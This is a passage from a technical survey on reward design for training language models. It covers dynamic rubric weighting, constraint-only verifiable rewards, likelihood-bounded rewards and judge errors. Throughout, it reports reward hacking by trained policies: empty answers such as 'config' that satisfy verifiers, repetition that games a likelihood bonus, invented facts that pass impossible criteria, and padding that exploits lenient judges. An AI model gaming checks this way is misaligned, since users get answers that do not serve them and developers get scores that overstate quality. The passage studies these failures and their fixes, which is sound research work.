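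The penalty for moving away from the reference model softens the jump. When the objective uses raw rewards, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model writes both kinds of notice equally often and β is 0.01, then raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.49 to 0.50 to 0.51 moves the share of long notices from 12 to 50 to 88 per cent, which is a smooth change but still very hard to tune.

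The landlord also gets a single notice rather than an average of many. Half of the mixed policy's notices ramble and the other half are unhelpful, so a landlord might well prefer a middling notice every time. No weights on these two scores can express that preference, which requires a rule based on the combination of scores within each response.

### Adjusting weights during training

Lu and colleagues propose changing the weights as the policy learns. They argue that some objectives are easier to learn than others, and that with fixed weights, training effort keeps going to the easy ones after the policy has mastered them. This is only partly true for GRPO, because a criterion no longer affects the update once every response meets it.

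Their simpler method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies all rewards by a factor, which is larger when the latest policy extends the Pareto front. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so this factor cancels out, just as a factor of 10 on every weight would. Unless their implementation leaves out that division, the differences they report between GRPO runs with and without this method presumably come from chance. The factor matters in algorithms that don't rescale rewards.

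Their other method changes the weights themselves. At each step it calculates, for each objective i, the gradient ∇J_i, which is the direction in which the parameters should move to improve that objective. It then updates the weight:

I_i = ∇J_i · Σ_k ∇J_k

w_i ← w_i exp(η I_i / μ)

Here η and μ control how fast the weights change, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. An objective gains weight if the model still has a lot to learn about it and learning it also helps with the others.

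Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three pass-or-fail rewards, for accuracy, concision and clarity. The three weights started equal, but the one on concision quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. The table gives their GRPO results, averaged over the best checkpoints of each run.

| Weights on accuracy, concision, clarity | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
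|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
| Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
| Adjusted during training | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |

The adjusted weights produced much shorter solutions with no loss of accuracy, even though concision ended up with less weight. With fixed weights, doubling the weight on accuracy raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, and putting more weight on concision didn't make solutions any shorter than in the accuracy-focused run.

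However, the paper also reports runs with the same fixed weights but different training settings, including the learning-rate schedule. In those runs, the weights in the third row gave 83.7 per cent accuracy, 650 tokens and 97.0 per cent clarity, nearly matching the results with adjusted weights. The training settings therefore seem to have mattered about as much as the method. Lu and colleagues also found limited gains for Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter responses reduced accuracy, a conflict between objectives that changing the weights can't remove.

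### MetaRubric

Most dynamic methods adjust a few broad objectives like these. *Focal Reward* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to individual criteria in a rubric. One difficulty is that each prompt has its own criteria, so there is little data on any one of them. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, deal with this by pooling similar criteria. Training runs in stages, and the weights change only between stages:

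1. Each criterion belongs to one of four severity classes: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have or contraindication (something the response must avoid). Their base weights are 4, 5, 6 and 8.
2. Each prompt has a twin in which one relevant fact is different, such as the patient's age. Criteria form a group if they have the same severity and the same label for how they change between the twins.
3. After each stage, a language model grades up to 96 responses. The error rate of a group, L_g, is the share of its criteria that responses fail, averaged so that prompts with many criteria don't dominate.
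4. Each group has an adjustment τ_g, which starts at 0. It rises if the group's error rate is above the mean of all groups and falls if it is below.

In symbols, with a step size of 0.1 and ω for the base weight:

τ_g ← τ_g + 0.1 (L_g − mean error)

w = ω exp(τ_g)

For example, if responses fail 70 per cent of the criteria in a must-have group and the mean failure rate is 40 per cent, τ rises by 0.03 and the weight goes from 6 to about 6.18.

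Three limits keep the weights close to the original priorities. No adjustment can go beyond ±log(6/5), so a weight can rise by at most 20 per cent. The adjustments must average zero, and a more severe class must always outweigh a less severe one with the same label. The first limit alone would let a should-have rise from 5 to 6 while a must-have fell from 6 to 5. The severity rule applies only within a label, so a should-have with one label can still outweigh a must-have with another.

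MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria between stages and gives credit only if the response contains and supports what the criterion asks for. It usually adds a reward based on whether a small model can answer questions using the response. Fan and Yoon compared the whole system with ordinary training on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, and on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard.

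| Model | Test | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| | HealthBench-Hard | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| | HealthBench-Hard | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | PubMedQA | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| | HealthBench-Hard | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric beat GRPO with a fixed rubric every time, but most of that gain disappears when the baseline is Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For Qwen3-8B on PubMedQA, the remaining gain is two questions out of 500.

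Fan and Yoon tested the adaptive parts by freezing the weights, the wording of the criteria, or both. Freezing both lowered Qwen3-4B's HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points. On this test, rewriting the criteria contributed more than changing the weights, but the reverse was true on a test about dental X-rays.

With both frozen, though, the system scored about 9.9 on HealthBench-Hard, lower than plain GRPO's 10.6 even though it had all the other additions. A policy trained from the start on MetaRubric's final rubric scored only 9.0. Fan and Yoon take this to mean that the sequence of changes matters, because criteria that help late in training may not help at the beginning. That could be right, but they ran each configuration only once, and scores may vary by a point or more between runs.

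### When a high error rate is misleading

A policy might often fail a criterion because it hasn't learned to meet it yet, because the criterion is impossible to meet, or because the judge is wrong. The argument for raising the weight of such criteria assumes the first reason.

Suppose a model-written rubric requires the landlord's notice to say which floors will lose water, but the landlord never specified them. A notice can then pass only if the model makes them up. While every notice fails, the error rate is 100 per cent, and a method like MetaRubric's raises the criterion's weight after every stage. The extra weight has no effect until the model writes a notice with an invented answer, such as "floors two to five". Only that notice passes, so the extra weight increases the reward for inventing an answer.

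Pooling makes this less severe, because one impossible criterion has little effect on a large group's error rate. But the mistaken increase in weight then applies to every criterion in the group.

A lenient judge causes the opposite problem. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that earned the credit. GPT-5.4-mini still gave credit in 69.8 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 82.0 per cent. If the judge is this lenient when it measures error rates, a criterion can lose weight because the policy seems to have mastered it, even though the responses don't meet it. MetaRubric measures error rates in a separate pass with stricter instructions, but that pass also uses GPT-5.4-mini.

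The gradient method of Lu and colleagues has a different weakness. It may give more weight to a criterion that the policy can easily exploit, because such a criterion may have a large gradient. This is particularly likely if the exploit also raises other scores, as padding might with a judge that scores long answers higher. An impossible criterion that every response fails has no gradient, so it tends to lose weight to the others.

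MetaRubric's 20 per cent limit keeps such mistakes small, but it also limits the benefit. In the group of eight notices, helpfulness needed a weight of 10 instead of 3 to match the influence of the word limit. A developer who allows larger changes should first check that at least one honest response can pass each criterion about to gain weight, and that a response without the required content fails it.

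## When checkable constraints displace the answer

Some developers leave judged criteria out of the reward and score only the constraints a program can check. A landlord's notice with three bullet points that read "Tuesday", "water" and "off" would then get the same full score as a perfect one.

### From Tülu 3 to IFBench

This method, IF-RLVR, began with *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR and used the method to train a family of open language models. Half of the 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems. The other half were ordinary instructions with constraints added from the IFEval benchmark, which has 25 types of constraint and a short Python function to check each one. A response that passed earned a reward of 10.

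The gains were small, with the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rising from 81.1 to 82.4. The researchers also found signs of over-optimisation. When they weakened the KL penalty and the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across benchmarks usually fell. They tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's reward, but advised against it because the results were noisier. They tested this only on school mathematics problems, where the verifier already checks the answer. A word-limit verifier checks only length, so a reward model's score has more to add.

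In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) extended the method. They suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraints instead of the general skill, so they built IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts based on real chatbot conversations. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, did well on IFEval but scored below 50 per cent on IFBench.

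For training, they took prompts from a public dataset and attached up to six constraints to each. These came from IFEval and from 29 new types that don't appear in IFBench. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = Σ v_i m_i w_i

Here v_i is the verifier's result for constraint i, m_i is a multiplier, and w_i is a weight. No term in the sum depends on whether the response answers the prompt.

The table shows how this affected the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, starting from a checkpoint already preference-trained with DPO. The last column gives the results with a reward model added.

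| Benchmark | Before | IF-RLVR | IF-RLVR with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The policy gained 19 points on IFBench, which shows that it learned more than a fixed list of constraints. Its score rose most on constraints about individual words, from 7.0 to 48.1. Training with several constraints per prompt also worked better than training with one, even though IFBench prompts have at most two.

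But the AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points, more than a third. Pyatkin and colleagues say the training "slightly harms" such evaluations, which understates the drop.

They also measured the harm on the constrained prompts themselves by having GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered the prompt with the constraint deleted. On both IFEval and IFBench, GPT-4.1 rated the trained policy's responses lower than the original policy's, even though the trained policy met more constraints.

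In an extreme example, the prompt is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response must also contain at least 972 words, four particular keywords, the word "interview" at least five times, and six highlighted sections. The policy repeats the required words in bold, over and over, and doesn't attempt the problem.

### Adding a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy gives the reward model a say once a response has met at least one constraint. If V is the verifier's reward and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

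- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score.

Suppose each constraint that the landlord's notice meets adds 1 to V. The three-word notice gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, assuming the reward model scores it poorly. A good notice that names the contractor meets only two constraints but gets 2 + 1 = 3, so it now beats the three-word notice. A good notice that meets all three gets 4. The difference between a good notice and a poor one is therefore 1.5, as much as one and a half constraints add, provided the notice meets at least one constraint. A notice that breaks all three gets 0, however good it is.

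Adding the reward model restored most of the lost AlpacaEval score but gave up about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the new model as slightly worse at following instructions, which fits its IFEval score much better than its IFBench score. The comparison isn't exact, because the run with the reward model sampled 8 responses per prompt and the standard set-up sampled 16.

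### Full marks for "No. 0 1 2 3 4,"

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in much newer models. They had frontier models respond to IFBench requests with and without the added constraints. Programs checked the constraints, and three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request.

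For one request, the judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation an average rating of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model's entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges gave this response 2.00, but it earns full credit on IFBench because it contains exactly five numbers.

Every model in this comparison answered well without the constraints and less well with them. The models that met the most constraints tended to lose the most quality. Rankings can hide this loss because Artificial Analysis, a widely used model comparison site, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score.

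Frontier models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what caused the loss. The OLMo 3 family gives better evidence because its developers released checkpoints from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint met more constraints and gave worse answers. But the later checkpoints were also trained on other tasks, so the constraint reward may not account for the whole decline.

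Yoon and colleagues therefore ran the training themselves, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a reasoning mode, and the Tülu 3 checkpoint that Pyatkin and colleagues had used. The 95,373 training prompts each had one to five constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints met. Quality fell in all five configurations. On average, the quality rating from GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96, while constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 per cent.

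The damage was worst on constraints about individual words, where constraint satisfaction also improved most. Responses to these prompts became much shorter. For example, one prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. The trained policy answered "config", which satisfies the constraint because a one-word response can't repeat anything.

### The term that the reward leaves out

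Bayes' rule shows what is missing from this reward. Write x for the request, c for the constraints and y for a response. The aim is a response with a high probability given both the request and the constraints, and this probability splits up as follows:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

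The first term measures whether the response meets the constraints, which is what a verifier checks, and IF-RLVR rewards only this term. The second term measures how likely the response would be for the same request without the constraints.

If the verifier makes no mistakes, p(c | y, x) is 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. The best response under the formula is then the passing response that is most likely as an answer to the request without the constraints. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," passes, but a model would hardly ever write it in reply to that request.

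The second term did fall during training. Yoon and colleagues measured it as the average log-probability per token under the original policy, given only the request:

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) Σ log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and y_<t stands for the tokens before token t. For the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning, IF-RLVR lowered ℓ from −1.50 to −5.91, which means a typical token's probability fell from about 22 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

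The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's responses to the whole prompt, constraints included. It discourages useful changes along with harmful ones, and it doesn't supply the missing term. When Yoon and colleagues raised its strength from 0.001 to 0.05, this model's quality returned to its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

The derivation is sound, but it concerns probability, and a likely response isn't necessarily a good one. This matters once a developer includes likelihood in the reward.

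### Why rewarding likelihood produces repetition

Yoon and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a likelihood bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ) for any response that met at least one constraint, but the policy learned to repeat itself.

Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model gives it a very high probability of appearing again. Suppose a 50-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.5, for a total of −75. The policy then adds 150 tokens of repetition at −0.1 each. The total falls to −90, but the average over all 200 tokens rises to −0.45, so the response gets a larger bonus without being more useful. Using the total instead would prevent this, but would favor short responses, because every extra token lowers the total.

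In the experiment, responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Quality dropped to 1.91, even lower than under ordinary IF-RLVR. The bonus never exceeded 0.1, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which probably enlarged the bonus's effect.

### CALIF's three regions

Yoon and colleagues' own method, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original policy writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraints (y_0) and one without (y_1). Their average log-probabilities given the request alone, ℓ_0 and ℓ_1, become the lower and upper limits of the range. The reward for a new response then depends on where its own ℓ falls:

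- Below ℓ_0, the response gets the verifier's reward and nothing more, because it may answer the request less well than the original policy did.
- Between ℓ_0 and ℓ_1, it gets the verifier's reward plus 0.1, provided that it meets at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ_1, it gets 0, because it is more predictable than a natural answer and may be repetitive.

If ℓ_0 happens to be higher than ℓ_1, no response gets a bonus, and the reward is still 0 above ℓ_1.

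For illustration, suppose the limits for the landlord's request are −1.8 and −1.2.

| Notice | Constraints met | ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and complete | 3 of 3 | −1.5 | 1.10 |
| "Tuesday", "water", "off" | 3 of 3 | −4.0 | 1.00 |
| Clear, but names the contractor | 2 of 3 | −1.5 | 0.77 |
| Repeats one sentence in every bullet | 3 of 3 | −0.5 | 0 |

Unlike the rule with the reward model, CALIF ranks the empty notice above the good one that breaks a constraint. This always happens at these settings because a prompt has at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2, twice the bonus. In a group made up of these four notices, the empty one would get an advantage of 0.66. But it ranks below a good notice that meets every constraint, and in a group split evenly between those two kinds, its advantage is −1.

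The size of the bonus seems to have little effect on quality, which stayed near its original level when Yoon and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.001 to 1.0. This makes sense given how GRPO rescales rewards.

Both limits proved necessary when Yoon and colleagues removed them one at a time from the training of the smaller Qwen3 model.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
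| None (original policy) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier plus likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

The empty answers return without the lower limit, and responses get longer and their quality declines without the upper one. Because each limit normally comes from a single random response, Yoon and colleagues also estimated them from eight responses. This made the range slightly narrower in one run and wider in another, but barely changed the results.

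### What CALIF gains and gives up

Across the five configurations, CALIF kept quality at its original level but improved constraint satisfaction much less than IF-RLVR did.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policies) | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF gained 7.66 points, 43 per cent of IF-RLVR's 17.95. Part of the 10-point difference is no loss, because it came from responses like "config". Part probably came from usable answers, and a user who needs exactly five numbers would get them less often from the CALIF policy. The published results don't separate these two kinds of response.

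CALIF's advantage is clearer on tests with broader requirements. On three benchmarks that use rubrics (AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench), CALIF beat the original policies in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR did so in 14. IF-RLVR beat CALIF in four comparisons, all on formatting, the area closest to IF-RLVR's training.

Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood range with a judge that gave the same bonus of 0.1 to responses it rated above average. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Tülu 3 had slightly better quality than under CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but met fewer constraints (26.89 per cent against 29.78). The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same instructions in training as the final evaluation did. CALIF also takes much less compute, since it needs at most one extra pass through the reference model for each response and no separate judge.

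CALIF assumes that the original policy already answers plain requests well. If it doesn't, the range protects mediocre answers, and a better answer that the original policy would rarely write gets no bonus. When a constraint requires the policy to copy part of the request, a response that does exactly what the user asked might exceed the upper limit and get 0, because copied text is very predictable.

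### Checking the intent

A judge can instead decide whether a response earns any reward. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the example of a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A program that looks for the brackets will accept "<<title>>", which copies the placeholder instead of giving a title.

Their reward is 1 only if the response passes every check. In the final check, IntentCheck, a judge works out what the user wanted and decides whether the response provides it. Peng and colleagues' hybrid checker also has a judge, but that judge scores the soft constraints and doesn't separately check whether the response does the task. The landlord's three-word notice would get 1 from CALIF but 0 with IntentCheck.

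With such a strict reward, every response could fail in many groups. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each candidate prompt eight times and kept the prompts on which one to four responses passed. They discarded 10,772 prompts because all eight responses failed. Some of these prompts probably had contradictory constraints.

"Trip wires" measure hacking with instructions that invite known tricks, such as copying a placeholder or repeating a letter to reach a word count. Programs check the responses for these tricks. The results are never used in the reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to avoid detection.

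IntentCheck reduced the rate of hacking on these instructions from 14.53 to 7.60 per cent. In a run with programs but no judge, the rate peaked at 65.74 per cent. A KL penalty didn't solve the problem here either. IntentCheck still cut hacking substantially with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but the 7-billion-parameter policy's average on general benchmarks fell by 2.25 points when its own base model did all the judging.

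IFEval scores did not reveal the hacking. A policy trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0 per cent despite a high hacking rate, while the best policy trained with IntentCheck scored 87.43. The trip wires are also limited to the tricks their designers thought of, and a one-word answer like "config" would probably get past them.

### Separate stages for soft and hard constraints

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, leave the constraint reward as it is and change what comes before it. Training has two stages:

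1. The policy learns soft constraints from preferences. Each prompt has one good response and three worse ones. A language model wrote the worse ones from altered prompts, which dropped half of the soft constraints, dropped all of them, or reversed them (asking for a casual tone in place of a formal one, for example).
2. The policy learns hard constraints through GRPO. The reward is the share of hard constraints that the response meets, as judged by programs.

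Hong and colleagues compared this with methods that trained on both kinds of constraint together. The table gives strict scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all constraints | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| RLVR on all constraints | 81.6 | 41.3 |
| DPO, then RLVR, both on all constraints | 84.5 | 41.1 |
| STAIF | 87.0 | 44.2 |

Separating the constraints added about 3 points on each benchmark over two mixed stages. These results come from single runs, and Hong and colleagues used IFEval to choose the best checkpoint, so the IFEval scores are probably a bit high.

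It is much less clear whether STAIF protects the answer. Hong and colleagues argue that it does, because scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 7.4 to 7.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 6.3 to 7.1 for Tülu 3. But MT-Bench requests don't include the kind of constraint that can lead to a response like "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Hong and colleagues don't report how well STAIF's responses on IFBench answer the requests.

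STAIF's second stage may make answers worse, because it uses a constraint-only reward, just like IF-RLVR. The Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 checkpoints had all been through preference training first, and their answers still got worse. The effects of STAIF's first stage might last longer because it uses the same complex prompts as the second, but testing this would require rating the constrained responses themselves.

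### Real conflict and avoidable loss

Some loss of quality comes from the constraint itself. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A good recipe needs to repeat words like "the", "add" and "cream", so even an excellent writer would produce a worse recipe under this rule. A one-sentence summary whose words must start with successive letters of the alphabet has the same problem.

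To separate the two kinds of loss, let Q_free be the quality of the best response to the plain request, Q_best the quality of the best response that also meets the constraint, and Q the quality of the response that the policy wrote. Then

Q_free − Q = (Q_free − Q_best) + (Q_best − Q)

The first bracket is the real conflict, which no reward can remove. The second is avoidable loss.

Q_best is unknown, but it is at least as high as the rating of any response that meets the constraint. On the prompt about the Python function, the original policy met the constraint with an explanation rated 7. The response "config" was rated 1, so at least 6 points of that loss were avoidable. On another prompt, the task was to define four musical terms, using a special marker in place of bullet points. The IF-RLVR policy listed the terms without defining them and was rated 1, while the CALIF policy used the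 marker, defined all four terms and was rated 6.

The same reasoning applies to averages. On prompts where both the original policy and the IF-RLVR policy met the constraints, quality fell by 1.26 points on average. The original responses met the same constraints with higher average quality, so this whole decline was avoidable. On prompts where only the trained policy succeeded, quality fell by 2.05 points, and part of that decline may come from real conflict between the constraints and quality. CALIF's decline on such prompts was just 0.28 points. But it succeeded on fewer new prompts, and those were probably easier, so the difference between 2.05 and 0.28 doesn't measure avoidable loss.

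Real conflict between a request and its constraint may be fairly rare in IFBench, because Pyatkin and colleagues checked the prompts by hand to exclude those where a model couldn't satisfy both. For their training data, they only avoided combining constraints that contradict one another. They paired constraints with requests at random, so a question about flower prices came to require the word "interview".

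When a response can't satisfy both the constraint and the request, the better choice depends on which matters more to the user. Someone who wants to cook tiramisu needs the recipe more than the unique words, but the reverse is true in a word game. A constraint-only reward always favours the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues' rule can let a good answer outweigh one broken constraint, and IntentCheck gives no reward unless the response satisfies both the constraint and the request. None of these rules accounts for which matters more to the user.

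### How far to trust the quality ratings

Language models supplied all the quality ratings in both studies of IFBench, and the rating method could exaggerate the loss in quality. The judge rates each response against the request with the constraint deleted. If the user asked for an emoji after every sentence, the judge may treat the emojis as a fault. A policy that obeys more constraints would then lose more points. Yoon and colleagues also asked the judge to consider depth and creativity, which may favour long answers over the short ones that IF-RLVR produces.

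These biases can't fully explain the results. The drop of 1.26 points comes from prompts where both policies obeyed the constraints, so the emojis would count against both. The judge wasn't simply rewarding length either, since it gave the repetitive 1,677-token responses the lowest rating of any policy in that experiment. And "config" plainly doesn't explain a function, regardless of how a judge rates it. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but human ratings could well show a different size.

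## When easy rubric criteria displace judgement and concision

A competent judge would give "No. 0 1 2 3 4," little credit as an explanation, so having a judge score every criterion prevents that kind of failure. But training can still damage qualities that the rubric covers poorly. The result is usually a long response that includes everything a rubric might ask for, much of it needless and some of it false.

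### Equal pay, unequal difficulty

The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to meet.
2. Some criteria are much easier for the policy to meet than others.
3. Training improves the policy fastest where a small change brings the most reward.
4. Some easy ways of meeting criteria make the response worse in other respects.

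If all four are true, the policy improves on the easy criteria first, and any low-weight quality that conflicts with them gets worse.

The first premise holds for any weighted average with fixed weights, and the second is hardly controversial. A landlord writing a notice can apologise in one stock sentence, but has to think about how tenants use water to work out what they need to know.

A simple model shows how strong the effect in the third premise can be. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each criterion, the log-odds of meeting it, and currently meets criterion k with probability p_k. One small step of gradient ascent on the expected reward, Σ w_k p_k, then raises p_k by an amount proportional to

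w_k [p_k (1 − p_k)]²

If 30 per cent of notices apologise and 2 per cent tell tenants how much water to store, then with equal weights the first figure rises about 115 times as fast as the second. A real policy's parameters affect many criteria at once, so the ratio is only illustrative. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the same point qualitatively in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, arguing that optimisation favours features such as verbosity because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

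The first three premises imply only that the policy learns the harder criterion slowly. The fourth explains why some qualities get worse. Each apology makes the notice longer, and so less concise. If the easy criterion had been clear wording, learning it would probably have improved the other qualities too.

### Teachers, test scores and fixed wages

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom developed this argument about people in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

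In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, t = (t_1, …, t_n), at a personal cost C(t). The employer can't observe effort directly, only noisy measurements with average values μ(t), and pays a rate α_k for each measurement plus a fixed wage β. The job is then worth this much to the worker:

α·μ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

The last term is the cost of an uncertain income, where r is the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes the noise. Only α·μ(t) and C(t) depend on effort, so the worker chooses the efforts that maximise α·μ(t) − C(t). If C(t) depends only on total effort, a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the others.

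Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should pay less for a measurable task when it competes for attention with tasks that are hard to measure. In some cases, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even though one task can be measured well.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this to AI. If a developer can't reliably reward a self-driving car for cooperating with other drivers, it may be better to reward speed less, or not at all. For the landlord's notice, this would mean lowering the weight on the apology because the judge is bad at recognising padding.

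The analogy with a trained policy fails in several ways. Workers have their own wishes and find some tasks more tiring than others, whereas *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the developer's failure to specify the right reward. A policy doesn't find a useful suggestion more tiring than an apology, so "difficulty" here means how rarely the policy produces something and how far its probabilities would have to move. The closest equivalent to C(t) is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of regularisation leads to different optimal solutions.

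A fixed wage doesn't work under GRPO either, because a policy that gets the same reward for every response learns nothing, whereas a teacher on a fixed wage still teaches.

The tasks also needn't compete. A teacher who spends an hour on test preparation has an hour less for everything else, whereas one response can meet thirty criteria. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains, multitask models allow for complements, where effort on one task makes another easier, as well as substitutes. So experiments are needed to determine whether rubric criteria displace other qualities.

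*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in AI. This helps developers, who can read every criterion and weight and list what the rubric leaves out.

### When the judge gives credit by mistake

The most thorough experiment on this comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two possible failures. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric omits something important. (They call the judge a verifier.)

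They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt came with a rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same responses on the same criteria but did not influence training.

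Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. They called this share the exploitation rate.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
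| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score, best (21.4 before training) | 29.3 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench score, last | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The HealthBench scores are for the medical runs. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points when the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

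Part of the rise may not be exploitation. Once the policy stops improving, there are few correct new credits, so the judge's random errors make up more of the total. But random errors wouldn't lower the HealthBench score, which fell by about a fifth of its earlier gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25 per cent, but their own table gives 19.)

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of the 53,447 mistaken credits, and another sort the explanations. The mistakes were of three kinds, each making up about a third:

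- The response met only part of a criterion, like a notice that gives one of the two times it should.
- The judge inferred something that the response didn't state, such as the time the water returns.
- The response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point, like a notice that says the water will be back "later".

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A better judge therefore makes far fewer of these errors without eliminating any kind.

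The panel is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collect responses, and measure how much less likely the policy is to produce those responses without the rubric. They call this difference the self-internalization gap, and it shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

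### When the rubric leaves something out

The medical run with the stronger judge is the important one for the second failure. The three panel models compared the trained policy's responses with the base model's, first with the rubric and then without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 per cent without it.

In the comparison without a rubric, the models rated each response from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

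| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
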